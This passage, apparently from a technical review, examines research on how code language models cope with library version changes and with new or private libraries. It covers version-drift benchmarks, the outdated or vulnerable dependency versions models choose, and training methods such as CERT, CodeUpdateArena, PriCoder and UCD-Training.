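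Warnings made up 284 of Claude Opus 4.7's 485 failures. If they had counted as passes, its pass rate over all nine entries of the matrix would have risen from 64 to 85 per cent. The paper does not give the number of warnings in each version, so the effect on the v1.3 scores cannot be calculated, but other results suggest it was large. Only 25 per cent of the programs GPT-5.4 wrote for v1.3 through Codex CLI passed in v1.3, whereas 69 per cent of the same programs passed in v2.0. Rasyidi and Faiz take this as a sign that the model drifted towards newer code.

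That explanation does not fit the programs it wrote for v0.43. Of these, 67 per cent passed in v0.43 and, by calculation from the reported averages, 29 per cent passed in v1.3 and 66 per cent in v2.0. Code that relied on features new in v2.0 would have failed in v0.43. The scores on tasks that involve running a circuit are also evidence against it. Across all the models, they averaged 0.316 for v0.43, 0.008 for v1.3 and 0.186 for v2.0. The fall to almost zero for every kind of model looks more like the effect of a warning that v1.3 produced whenever a program ran a circuit than a gap in what the models knew.

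One problem with this reading is that a program using a feature that v1.3 marks for removal and v2.0 removes should crash in v2.0. Some of the warnings may instead have come from code inside Qiskit or a companion package rather than the model's own code. Either way, the middle column is weak evidence that the strongest models knew less about v1.3. Warnings explain few of the weakest models' failures. Llama 4 Scout produced only 35 warnings, while 901 of its failures were import errors, which occur when a program tries to load something that does not exist under that name.

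The tests also pass some incorrect programs. In the published task set, *quantum api drift*, one task is to turn a given matrix into a quantum gate and apply it to a circuit. The test checks that the result is a non-empty circuit with two qubits, so a circuit with the wrong gate would pass. The scores therefore measure whether the code runs in a given version, not whether it does what the user wanted.

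Rasyidi and Faiz also tested whether models could repair their own code. They selected programs that passed in the intended version but failed in a newer one. The model received the program, the error message, the task and notes on what had changed between the versions, and had one attempt to fix the program. Excluding Codex CLI, success rates ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.3 to 0.59 for Grok 4.20.

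These overall rates combine very different results for the two target versions. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired all 14 of its programs for v2.0, but only 6 of its 51 for v1.3. No model repaired more than a third of its programs for v1.3. Notes on what has changed can help a model replace a function that no longer exists, but they are less useful if the program already works and the failure is a warning from somewhere else. The low overall rates are therefore poor evidence against supplying documentation, particularly as the models had only one try.

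### Which versions models choose

In these tests, the user names the version, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) left the choice to the model in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*. They gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and told them to write a version number beside each library they imported. In a second condition, the models listed the libraries in a separate requirements file. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95 per cent of libraries beside its imports, but for only 6 per cent in the requirements file.

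When the models wrote a version beside each import, they mostly named old releases, and often the same ones. Version 2.31.0 made up 75 per cent of the versions given for requests, a library for fetching web pages. Depending on the model, the median release was 9 to 31 months older than the model's cutoff. The researchers got the cutoffs behind both extremes by asking the models, which is unreliable. For GPT-5.4, whose cutoff they did not get this way, the lag was about 16 months. These lags are consistent with the weaker results for evolving functions in recent releases.

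About 11 per cent of the version numbers matched no published release. Some were close to real ones. For example, several models specified version 4.8.0 of OpenCV, an image-processing library, although its releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74.

Many of the real versions would not install together. On Python 3.12, installation failed for 124 of the 1,000 tasks with GPT-5.4's choices and for 472 with Qwen3-235B's, most often because different libraries had conflicting requirements. Others failed because they needed distutils, a module that Python 3.12 no longer includes. On a separate set of tasks, 91 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs installed and passed an automatic check of their API use on Python 3.10, but only 34 per cent did on Python 3.12. The versions it chose were therefore mostly compatible with one another but dated from an earlier period.

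Between 37 and 56 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model, involved at least one library version with a publicly recorded security flaw. That range partly reflects the study's method. The researchers assumed the latest release as of February 2026 when a model gave no version, and they drew their tasks only from libraries with at least one flaw on record. Django 6.0.1 was the most frequent vulnerable version, probably because of the assumption about missing versions. GPT-5.4's results provide a rough baseline. In the requirements-file condition, it almost never gave a version, so the researchers assumed the latest release for nearly every library, and 28 per cent of tasks were affected. When it chose nearly all the versions itself, 46 per cent were affected.

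Between 72 and 91 per cent of the flaws were public before the models' cutoffs, so the models could in principle have learned about them. Telling the models to avoid versions with known flaws made little difference, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share of affected tasks rose from 51 to 55 per cent. Giving the models a list of recommended versions reduced the share of affected tasks to between 11 and 28 per cent, depending on the model. The list also made more programs run. On a set of tasks with tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate rose from 7 to 46 per cent, while GPT-5.4, whose own version choices had seldom prevented installation, stayed at just under half.

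## Experiments that train on a library's own code and documentation

The version benchmarks do not show whether further training would correct the errors they revealed. The easiest text to obtain for training is a library's own source code and, usually, its manual. Other people have also written many programs with popular libraries, and the earliest of these experiments used those programs as training data.

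### Programs that use a library

In *CERT*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) continued pretraining two small code models, PyCodeGPT (110 million weights) and CodeGen (350 million), on public Python files that use either NumPy or pandas, a library for handling tables of data. They trained separate models for the two libraries, using about 610,000 files for pandas and 2.62 million for NumPy.

CERT relies on the fact that programs using the same library often share a structure and differ mainly in their names and values. It makes a sketch of each file by replacing the programmer's constants with placeholders, so that `pd.read_csv("june.csv")` becomes `pd.read_csv(string)`. It trains one copy of the model on the sketches alone and another on files in which each function or class comes directly after its own sketch. Given a new task, the first copy writes 200 sketches, and the second turns the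 most frequent one into a finished program.

The tests consisted of 101 problems for each library, adapted from questions on Stack Overflow. The table gives pass@1 in per cent.

| Model and training | pandas | NumPy |
|---|---|---|
| PyCodeGPT, original | 12.75 | 18.04 |
| PyCodeGPT, trained on the files as they were | 19.80 | 20.50 |
| PyCodeGPT, CERT | 28.42 | 31.47 |
| CodeGen, original | 14.24 | 19.31 |
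| CodeGen, trained on the files as they were | 21.07 | 27.33 |
| CodeGen, CERT | 26.40 | 32.00 |

Continued pretraining without sketches added 2.5 to 8 percentage points, and sketches added another 5 to 11. The improvement was mostly in how often the model solved a problem on its first attempt. With 100 attempts, continued pretraining without sketches left PyCodeGPT's score on the pandas problems almost unchanged at 60 per cent and lowered its NumPy score from 63 to 56 per cent.

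These gains are not evidence that a model can learn a new library, because the researchers took the pandas and NumPy files from the same 13 million files on which they had originally trained PyCodeGPT. The extra training focused the model on one library but added no new files. The library files may not account for the whole gain, either. When the researchers applied CERT to all 13 million files, PyCodeGPT reached 20.58 per cent on the pandas problems, slightly more than after plain training on the pandas files, though it fell below the original model on the NumPy problems. A newly released library also doesn't have 610,000 programs to train on.

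### Learning to read documentation

A company's private library has few users, and none of their code is public. Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, therefore tried to teach a general skill instead, which was to read the description of an unfamiliar function and then call it correctly. They collected the documentation of 31 popular Python libraries and 4.54 million files that use them. They split each file into blocks, such as single functions, and placed a list of the APIs that the block uses in front of it. Each entry gave the API's name, its signature and the first sentence of its description. A block that used gauge would have looked roughly like this:

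```python
# load_readings(path, delimiter=","): Loads measurements from a text file.
readings = load_readings("june.csv", delimiter=";")
```

The researchers shuffled each list and added unrelated APIs at a rate of 5 per cent, because a real search also returns some irrelevant results. They then continued pretraining the 350-million-parameter CodeGen on this text for about a day and a half on eight GPUs, and named the result CodeGenAPI.

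They tested it on 50 problems for TorchData, a library for feeding data to machine-learning models that appeared after CodeGen's training data ended. They also made two imitation private libraries by changing the names in public ones. In the copy of pandas, `pandas` became `monkey`, `dataframe` became `knowledgeframe` and the function `isin` became `iscontain`. BeatNum was a similar copy of NumPy. The renaming alone reduced the score of Codex, an early OpenAI code model with 12 billion weights, from 18.88 to 1.47 per cent on the pandas problems. The functions still did the same things, so Codex's ability to solve these problems depended almost entirely on the familiar names.

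The next table compares CodeGen with CodeGenAPI, with and without oracle documentation (pass@1, per cent).

| Problems | CodeGen, no documentation | CodeGenAPI, no documentation | CodeGen, with documentation | CodeGenAPI, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchData | 6.72 | 7.19 | 9.84 | 20.23 |
| Renamed pandas | 0.95 | 1.19 | 2.14 | 4.59 |
| Renamed NumPy | 5.15 | 4.44 | 9.47 | 9.62 |

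Training made little difference when the prompt contained no documentation. When the prompt did contain documentation, training roughly doubled the score on TorchData and on the renamed pandas. It did not help on the renamed NumPy, where the main difficulty was often array arithmetic such as `a[:, None] + b*2`, which involves no named function.

CodeGenAPI didn't become better at recalling the 31 public libraries either, although it had trained on millions of programs that use them. Without documentation, it scored 13.58 per cent on the original pandas problems and 16.55 per cent on the NumPy ones, both below CodeGen's scores in the first table. Plain training on one library's files had raised CodeGen's scores by about 7 and 8 points. A likely reason is that CodeGenAPI's training examples always included the signature. If the line above a call contains the word `delimiter`, the model can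 predict that word by copying it, so training does little to store the name in the model's weights. The training was also spread over 31 libraries instead of one.

In an extended version of the work, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models*, trained larger models in the same way. With oracle documentation on the TorchData problems, the training raised pass@1 from 7.22 to 16.54 per cent at 350 million weights, from 18.80 to 33.32 at 2 billion, and from 24.72 to 45.23 at 6 billion. (The smallest model's scores differ from those above because the researchers changed how they sampled its programs.)

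With usage examples in front of each block instead of signatures and descriptions, the smallest model did much better, scoring 26.64 per cent, while the largest did about as well as before. On a harder set of problems adapted from real projects, many of which needed more than ten APIs, the 6-billion-parameter model improved from 7.24 to only 13.26 per cent even when given the right documentation.

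### Training on the description of a change

Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024), in *CodeUpdateArena*, tested whether a model can train on a piece of documentation and then work without seeing it again. They had GPT-4 invent changes to real Python functions, so that no model could have seen the changes before. In one, `math.pow` gains an `inverse` parameter, which makes it return $1/x^y$ instead of $x^y$. For each change, GPT-4 wrote a description, the new signature, a paragraph of documentation, tests and an implementation. The researchers kept an implementation only if it passed at least 70 per cent of the tests and more of them than the old function did. They then removed duplicates and trivial changes by hand.

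The finished benchmark has 161 changes to 54 functions and 670 programming tasks meant to be solved with them. One task is to compute the present value of a future payment, $1/(1+r)^n$, which the updated `math.pow` does in one call. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test with the updated function installed and fails at least one with the old function. This excludes programs that solve the task without the new feature.

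For each change, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model and trained a LoRA adapter for ten steps on only the note describing the change. They used three open models, each with about 7 billion weights. They also tested the models on 82 general programming problems to see what the training had damaged. All figures are pass@1 percentages.

| Model | Tasks: original model | Tasks: trained on the note | Tasks: note in the prompt | General problems: original model | General problems: trained on the note |
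|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 39.8 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 67.1 | 56.4 |

Training on the note did not help with the tasks that needed it, and it lowered each model's score on unrelated problems by 9 to 11 points.

The notes did contain the necessary information. With the note in the prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 2.7 to 34.1 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.9 to 58.7. The open models gained only 2 to 9 points from the same text, so they were poor at using the new features even when they could look them up. Perfect recall of the note might have gained them little more. The training failed, but it was never likely to improve models of this kind much.

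The training also resembled the set-up that failed in the experiments with invented biographies, where models that saw one unvaried text per person memorised the text but could not extract the facts. Training for two or five steps gave nearly the same result as training for ten, the most tested. The adapter's small size is unlikely to be the cause. In CodeLlama it had about 4 million weights, which can store about 8 million bits at the capacity given earlier. An average documentation paragraph of 129 tokens takes only about 2,000 bits, even if every token is unpredictable. Adapters of the same size also brought the three models to between 22.9 and 29.4 per cent when trained on worked examples of the change instead of the note. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) nevertheless uses adapters of rank 128 instead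 of 8 for the same benchmark, on the grounds that code needs more capacity.

Liu and colleagues left deprecations out of the benchmark, so their results mostly concern new features, for which the model has no older usage to unlearn. Even so, training on the note describing a feature did not enable models to use it in programs.

### Memorised signatures

The model in that experiment might have failed to learn the note, or might have learned it without being able to use it. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities more clearly, although its main purpose was different. Developers often publish models in a compressed form that stores each weight as one of 16 levels. In-cell learning changes each weight so little that it still rounds to its published level, so users can remove the update and recover the original model exactly.

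In one test of the method, the researchers taught Qwen3 models about cyclopts, a Python library for building command-line programs. They used a version newer than the models' training data. A script read the signatures of 67 functions and classes from the installed package, and the first training text listed each signature in three forms. The model learned this text well, reaching a loss of 0.33, or a typical probability of about 72 per cent for each correct token. But when the researchers asked the 4-billion-weight model questions in plain English, such as the name of a function's second parameter, it was right only 2.7 per cent of the time.

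They then added text that restated the order of the parameters. For gauge, the addition would have been a numbered list and a sentence such as "`load_readings` takes `path` first, then `delimiter`". The added text never used the wording of the test questions. Accuracy on the same questions rose to 31 per cent for the 4-billion-weight model. The 1.7-billion-weight model reached 35 per cent, and the 8-billion-weight model reached 31 per cent.

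This is the same effect that Allen-Zhu and Li found with biographies, but in a real library. However, the questions were about the positions of parameters, which the added sentences stated, so some of the improvement may reflect practice at counting parameters. Programmers usually need to know a parameter's name and seldom its position, so a model could fail these questions and still write a correct call.

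Another test was closer to programming. The model was given the start of a call, such as `obj = cyclopts.App(`, and told to finish it so that only the second parameter was set. A value without a name would go to the first parameter, so the model had to name the second. A script then checked the answer against the real signature. After training on the fuller text, the three models scored between 0 and 1.1 per cent, which looks like complete ignorance of the library.

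The researchers checked this by giving the original models the same test on `csv`, `argparse` and `json`, standard Python modules that were certainly common in the training data. The models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights solved 0, 1 and 4 of 56 tasks. Most of their answers were either plausible complete calls with extra or invented parameters, or text that was not a valid call. The models were failing to follow the instruction, so their near-zero scores on cyclopts can't be used to judge how well they knew the library.

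The researchers therefore removed the instruction and compared the probabilities of different names appearing after the opening bracket. The candidates were the correct parameter name, the function's other parameters and four names from elsewhere in the library. Random guessing would rank the correct name first 10.6 per cent of the time.

| Model size | cyclopts, before | cyclopts, after | Python's own modules, before | Python's own modules, after |
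|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.2% | 28.6% | 17.9% | 10.7% |
| 4 billion | 14.3% | 37.9% | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| 8 billion | 14.8% | 37.4% | 28.6% | 26.8% |

A model with 27 billion weights also improved on cyclopts, from 21.4 to 38.5 per cent. The original models scored above chance on a library they had not been trained on, presumably because some parameter names are easy to guess. Since several of the candidates were real parameters of the same function, even a model that had learned the signature perfectly might not have scored 100 per cent. The lower scores on Python's own modules suggest some forgetting, but the drops were only four, four and one of the 56 tasks.

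So the training made the models more likely to choose the right name in code. But all the "after" figures come from models trained on the fuller text, and the study reports no such ranking for models trained on the signature lists alone, so it is unclear how much the restatement contributed. The study also leaves open whether a better ranking leads to programs that run.

Another experiment trained the 4-billion-weight model separately on each of eight familiar Python libraries and tested whether it could pick correct calls over wrong ones. Its score rose by an average of 10.7 points on the seven libraries where it had started below 28 per cent. On `requests`, where it had started at 31.1 per cent, it gained only 2.7 points, although the training loss fell as much as it did for most of the others. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to use the library. It is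 less certain that gains shrink above a starting score of about 30 per cent, because this apparent threshold depends on a single library and the scores were noisy. For example, the starting score for `json` was 9.5 per cent on one graphics processor and 14.3 per cent on another.

### Whole libraries at 14 billion weights

A library's source code shows how its parts fit together much more fully than its signatures do. In *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs*, Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on the complete source of four libraries created in or after March 2025. Three of them, sqlgen, reaction and Hexi, are written in C++, and LEANN is written in Python. The libraries range from about 5,700 to 14,200 lines of code.

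The researchers continued pretraining Qwen3-14B-Base, updating all its weights. They ordered the source files so that any two that depend on each other appeared side by side in at least one training sample, and they mixed in general material on code, mathematics and science as replay. Their full method, UCD-Training, then fine-tunes the model on generated exercises about the library and averages 38.5 per cent on their tests. In one run they replaced those exercises with general ones, so the source code was the only training material about the library.

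The table compares the results of that run (pass@1, per cent) with two baselines. One is the same 14-billion-parameter model after OSS-Instruct, an existing method that fine-tunes a model on tasks invented from snippets of code. The other is the best of five larger models that were neither trained on the library nor given its documentation.

| Library | Source code and general exercises | Same model after OSS-Instruct | Best larger model, untrained |
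|---|---|---|---|
| sqlgen | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| reaction | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Hexi | 24.4 | 20.3 | 17.0 |
| LEANN | 10.5 | 27.5 | 20.8 |

The model trained on the source code could do almost nothing on sqlgen and reaction. But it outscored all five of the larger models on Hexi, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and Ou and colleagues conclude that pretraining on the source had already given it meaningful knowledge of that library.

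The evidence for this is weak, because the paper gives no score for Qwen3-14B-Base before any training. The larger models are a poor substitute for that baseline, since they differ from Qwen3-14B-Base in much more than their exposure to Hexi. The nearest comparison is with OSS-Instruct, where the 4.1-point difference is fewer than three of the 64 Hexi tasks. Hexi also seems to be the easiest of the C++ libraries to guess. The five untrained models solved between 11 and 17 per cent of its tasks, but at most 2 per cent of those for sqlgen or reaction.

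The results on LEANN don't support the claim either. The source-trained model scored about half as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no added training, and well below the same Qwen model after OSS-Instruct. Over all four libraries, the source-trained model averaged 8.9 per cent, compared with 9.1 for Claude. More passes through the source code seem unlikely to help, because when the researchers varied the number of passes in the full method, one pass gave the best results.

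In these experiments, training on source code or documentation alone taught models to reproduce signatures. When researchers restated the signatures in prose, models of 1.7 to 27 billion weights also learned to favour the right parameter name. Models of 7 billion weights trained on the notes, and models of 14 billion trained on the source code, did not clearly improve at writing working programs without documentation. Larger models might gain more, since Han and colleagues found that larger models needed less restated text to learn from books. However, none of these experiments trained a model of more than 14 billion weights on source code or documentation alone and then had it write whole programs with the library.

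## Experiments that generate training examples for new and private libraries

Programs that call a library are the training examples closest to what users will ask a model to write, but a new library has very few of them. Ou and colleagues built their benchmark, UnseenCodeBench, from the four recent libraries they trained their models on. Almost no outside programs use these libraries. The largest, sqlgen, has 14,164 lines of source code but had only 131 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users star projects that interest them.

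Two methods published in early 2026, PriCoder and UCD-Training, have a model write the missing examples and then train on them.

### The supply of public examples

Every library starts without examples, but programmers used to supply some by asking each other questions in public. In March 2014, they posted about 207,000 questions on Stack Overflow, the best-known question-and-answer site for programming. The monthly number fell to 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and to 969 in September 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*).

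AI is only part of the cause of the decline in Stack Overflow questions. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), the yearly total had already fallen from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, and newcomers had long complained of hostile moderation. The total then fell to 109,000 within three years. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), an early attempt to isolate ChatGPT's effect, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6 per cent relative to those sites after ChatGPT's release.

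Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) relates that Stack Overflow's head of community responded to reports of decline by saying that the knowledge has not disappeared and that people now reach it in a different way. That is true of the archive of some 24 million questions, but older questions do not cover a library released last month. The loss of useful text may still be smaller than the loss of questions. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites findings that posts about the most widely used languages fell furthest and that the remaining questions are harder and better documented. But routine questions repeat the same facts in many different words, and such variation in wording helped models extract facts in the experiments with invented biographies.

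If models also steered programmers away from new libraries, fewer people would write about those libraries, which could worsen the shortage. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. The models used pandas in 58 per cent of the tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions whose GitHub stars were growing twice as fast. When they set up a web server, they chose the older Flask in 88 per cent of answers and the newer FastAPI in 9 per cent. The study used models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may choose differently. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also found that models succeed more often with mainstream languages and frameworks than with niche ones.

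Coding agents, which work inside an existing project, use a wider range of libraries. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 code changes that agents had proposed to public projects and counted 3,988 different external libraries. But only 1.3 per cent of the changes added a library that the project did not already depend on, so the variety mostly reflects choices people had already made and is weak evidence of what an agent would pick for a new project.

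There is good evidence that public questions are disappearing and some evidence that models have favoured established libraries. No one has yet measured whether the models' preferences reduce the use of new libraries, and hence the text about them, so a self-reinforcing shortage is plausible but unproven. Twist and colleagues suggest such a loop without testing it, and Gu and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effect of AI from the advantage popular technologies already had. This loop is hardly relevant to private libraries, because their users never discussed them in public.

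### What happens when a model simply writes examples

The easiest way to get more examples is to give a model the library's documentation and ask for some. Zhang and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 6.7 billion weights, and ndonnx, a Python library that builds machine-learning models from array operations. They asked for 200 tasks with solutions. In the latest version of their paper, 74 per cent of the solutions used fewer than four of the library's functions and 46 per cent had obvious runtime errors (84 and 57 per cent in an earlier version). Many of the errors came from calling functions that do not exist or calling real ones incorrectly.

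Both problems arise because the model doesn't know the library. It keeps to simple tasks that need few functions, and it guesses at the rest. The realistic tasks that Zhang and colleagues later wrote for ndonnx need an average of 4.56 of its functions. When another model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, generated a whole training set this way, its examples covered only 72 of the library's 179 functions. A model trained on such a set would get no examples of most of the library's functions and would learn some calls that cannot work.

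### How PriCoder builds its examples

Zhang and colleagues designed PriCoder to spread the examples over the whole library and to test each one before keeping it. PriCoder records its work as a graph in which each point is either the documentation of one function or a finished example, made up of a task and its solution. Arrows lead to each example from the functions or earlier examples that the model started from.

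The first examples start from functions. PriCoder draws between one and five functions at random, shows the model their documentation and asks for a task and a solution based on them. The draw favours functions that have few examples so far. If $c_i$ accepted examples already use function $i$, its weight in the draw is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{(c_i + 1)^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.7. A function with no examples has a weight of 1, and one with nine examples has a weight of about 0.2.

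PriCoder builds later examples from existing ones. It draws two or three and asks the model to combine them into a larger task with a new solution. For gauge, one example might load a semicolon-separated file and another might average readings by day. The combined task would be to report daily averages from a semicolon-separated file. PriCoder can then use the result in further combinations. The final training set has two combined examples for every one that started from functions.

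Each new example has to pass three filters. The first checks that the code is valid Python. The second runs the solution, with the library installed, against at least three tests that the model wrote. The third uses a model to judge whether the task is realistic and whether the solution does what the task asks. PriCoder builds only on examples that pass, so a mistake in a rejected example cannot spread to later ones.

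The second filter removes the most examples. On ndonnx, 15 to 44 per cent of the examples that reached it passed, depending on the model, compared with 82 to 98 per cent at the first filter and 96 to 98 per cent at the third. Multiplying the three pass rates shows that Qwen2.5-Coder 7B generated about 2.4 examples for each one that PriCoder kept, and DeepSeek-Coder about 8.

This filter also allows a model to learn something from its own output. The model's guesses about an unfamiliar function are often wrong, but many of the wrong ones crash or fail a test and are removed. The remaining examples therefore contain information that came from running the library. The tests are incomplete, and on average they executed only 56 to 59 per cent of the lines in the solutions. The third filter seems reliable for what it does. The researchers inspected 100 examples it had accepted and found 99 valid,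 though 14 of 100 rejected examples were also valid.

### What the models learned from PriCoder

Zhang and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for each model and library, without continued pretraining. The training examples were written by the same model, so a stronger model's knowledge could not explain the result. They used 20,000 examples for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda, a library for running Python code on Nvidia's graphics processors. Five experienced programmers wrote the test tasks, 169 for ndonnx and 187 for numba-cuda, and favoured tasks that need several functions together.

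Even the best untrained model could rarely give a function's exact signature. It was right 0.2 per cent of the time for ndonnx and 7.3 per cent for numba-cuda. The table gives pass@1 in per cent, with no documentation in the prompt.

| Model | ndonnx, before | ndonnx, after | numba-cuda, before | numba-cuda, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.36 | 48.17 | 10.59 | 24.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 23.37 | 47.99 | 16.04 | 35.61 |
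| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.86 | 32.31 | 8.13 | 23.58 |

The smallest of these gains is 13.53 points. When the models had up to five attempts at each task, the largest gain from these training sets was 31.66 points, for DeepSeek-Coder on ndonnx. In five of the six cases in the table, the trained model also outperformed the original model, even when the original model had oracle documentation.

After training, the share of the necessary ndonnx functions that appeared in a program rose from 21 to 62 per cent, averaged over the three models, and the share of calls to functions that do not exist fell from 26 to 4 per cent. For numba-cuda, the share of necessary functions rose from 26 to 56 per cent, and the share of calls to nonexistent functions fell from 8 to 3 per cent. An average of 58 per cent of the numba-cuda programs ran without an error after training, but only 28 per cent passed the tests.

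The improvement came from learning the particular library rather than from getting used to the form of the tasks, which is similar for the two libraries. Zhang and colleagues checked this by training models on the examples for one library and testing them on the other. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 23.55 per cent on ndonnx, almost the same as without training, and its score on numba-cuda fell to 12.57 per cent. The improvement also did not depend on near-copies of the test tasks. When the researchers removed the training examples most similar to the test tasks, the scores were about the same as when they removed an equal number at random.

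The examples also had to show the library in use. In a further run, the researchers trained the model to write a function's implementation from its signature and description, using the library's own source as the answer. Qwen2.5-Coder's score dropped from 16.04 to 2.41 per cent on numba-cuda and from 23.37 to 19.76 per cent on ndonnx. This was a demanding test of source code as training material, because the model was trained to write the library's internal code but tested on writing programs that call the library. The training may have taught it to give the wrong kind of answer.

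The next table shows how removing parts of PriCoder changed pass@1 (in per cent). The researchers again used Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, with the same number of training examples for each trained version.

| Training data | ndonnx | numba-cuda |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.37 | 16.04 |
| Examples written from the documentation, unfiltered | 32.96 | 17.91 |
| PriCoder without the filters | 43.85 | 28.45 |
| PriCoder without the graph | 44.85 | 32.57 |
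| PriCoder | 47.99 | 35.61 |

Removing either the filters or the graph lowered scores by 3 to 7 points, while removing both lowered them by 15 to 18. Coverage may be part of the reason, since on ndonnx the simple method left out 107 of the 179 functions and the other three versions covered them all. The version without the graph used only about two functions per example, roughly the same as the simple method, but scored 12 points higher on ndonnx. Correct examples that cover every function therefore seem to matter more than practice with long combinations, although that practice still helps.

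Additional training examples brought diminishing gains. With five attempts per task, DeepSeek-Coder solved 33.3 per cent of the ndonnx tasks before training, 50.6 per cent after training on 1,000 examples, 61.5 per cent after 10,000 and 68.5 per cent after 40,000. About half of the total improvement came from the first 1,000 examples.

A team can also reuse the examples when it changes models. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better when trained on Qwen2.5-Coder's ndonnx examples than on its own, scoring 53.9 instead of 50.6 per cent with five attempts. The same examples raised the score with one attempt (pass@1) from 15.92 to 41.66 per cent for a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion weights, and from 24.62 to 53.20 per cent for one with 14 billion. After training, the 3-billion-weight model did much better on this library than the untrained 14-billion-weight model.

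Zhang and colleagues describe the effect on general programming as negligible, which fits the results for Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama better than those for DeepSeek-Coder. On two standard sets of Python problems, pass@1 for the first two models fell by at most 2.6 points and sometimes rose slightly. For DeepSeek-Coder, it fell by 6.1 points on one set after training on ndonnx and by 6.4 points on the other after training on numba-cuda.

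### How UCD-Training builds its exercises

PriCoder starts from documentation and needs a separate description of each function. UCD-Training, a method by Ou and colleagues, starts from the library's source code and also uses its tests. It combines continued pretraining with supervised fine-tuning.

A program first turns the source into a code graph, whose nodes are files, classes, functions, methods and global variables, and whose arrows show which of them call, include or depend on others. For continued pretraining, UCD-Training uses the part of the graph that links files. An earlier technique puts all the files in one sequence, with dependencies in a consistent order, and cuts the sequence into pieces that fit the model's input. If file A uses both B and C, and the cut falls between B and C, no piece contains both A and C. UCD-Training follows each chain of dependencies separately, so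 one piece contains A and B and another contains A and C. When a chain is too long for one piece, the next piece begins with the last file of the previous one. A file that belongs to many chains appears in the training text many times.

The fine-tuning stage uses three kinds of exercises. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an open model with 671 billion weights, writes most of the material, including worked reasoning for each answer.

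The simplest exercises each cover a single arrow in the graph. For gauge, one might state that `load_readings` calls `split_line`. The method rewords each such fact in five ways and adds one false version with an invented name, so that the model is also trained to recognise functions that do not exist.

The second kind requires several functions. UCD-Training picks functions that the maintainers used together in the library's tests, because a random selection would often make no sense as a program. It gives DeepSeek the source code of those functions and of everything they depend on, and prompts it to write an exam question with a reference answer and marking criteria. The questions ask for an explanation, a missing piece of code or a complete program. A filter then checks that every function in the reference answer exists and receives the right number of arguments. DeepSeek then writes out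 its reasoning and its own answer, and a second filter compares that answer with the reference.

The third kind turns the tests themselves into programming tasks. Suppose gauge came with this test:

```python
def test_semicolon_file():
    readings = load_readings("june.csv", delimiter=";")
    assert len(readings) == 30
```

The second line shows how to use the library, and the third checks the result. UCD-Training moves the working code into a separate function, has a model write a description of what it does, and keeps the check as a test. The model being trained must write the function from the description. DeepSeek attempts this first, with the relevant source code available, and UCD-Training keeps its reasoning only if the resulting program compiles and passes the test.

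The finished sets had about 35,000 exercises for sqlgen (more than two per line of its source code), 20,000 each for reaction and Hexi, and 6,000 for LEANN.

### Results on UnseenCodeBench

UnseenCodeBench has 252 tasks, 60 for sqlgen and 64 for each of the other libraries. Engineers picked combinations of public functions, had a model draft the tasks and tests, and checked the results by hand. Ou and colleagues compared UCD-Training with larger models that received snippets of the library's code through retrieval, and with COTTON, an existing training method that adds generated step-by-step reasoning to the solutions. The table gives pass@1 in per cent.

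| Model | sqlgen | reaction | Hexi | LEANN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 14.1 | 20.8 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with retrieval | 9.5 | 2.2 | 39.4 | 34.5 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3 14B, COTTON | 16.2 | 18.8 | 39.1 | 50.9 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, UCD-Training | 19.1 | 20.0 | 38.8 | 47.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3 14B, UCD-Training | 22.2 | 29.1 | 47.2 | 55.2 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3 14B, one model for all four libraries | 19.8 | 27.2 | 46.1 | 50.9 | 36.0 |

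Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score of the five models tested with retrieval. The trained 14-billion-parameter model beat it by 17.1 points, and the 8-billion-parameter model by 10.1. (The paper's text gives the 10.1-point margin alongside the 14-billion-parameter model's score.) Training one model on all four libraries lowered scores by only 2.5 points on average, which matters for a company that wants to run a single model for many internal libraries.

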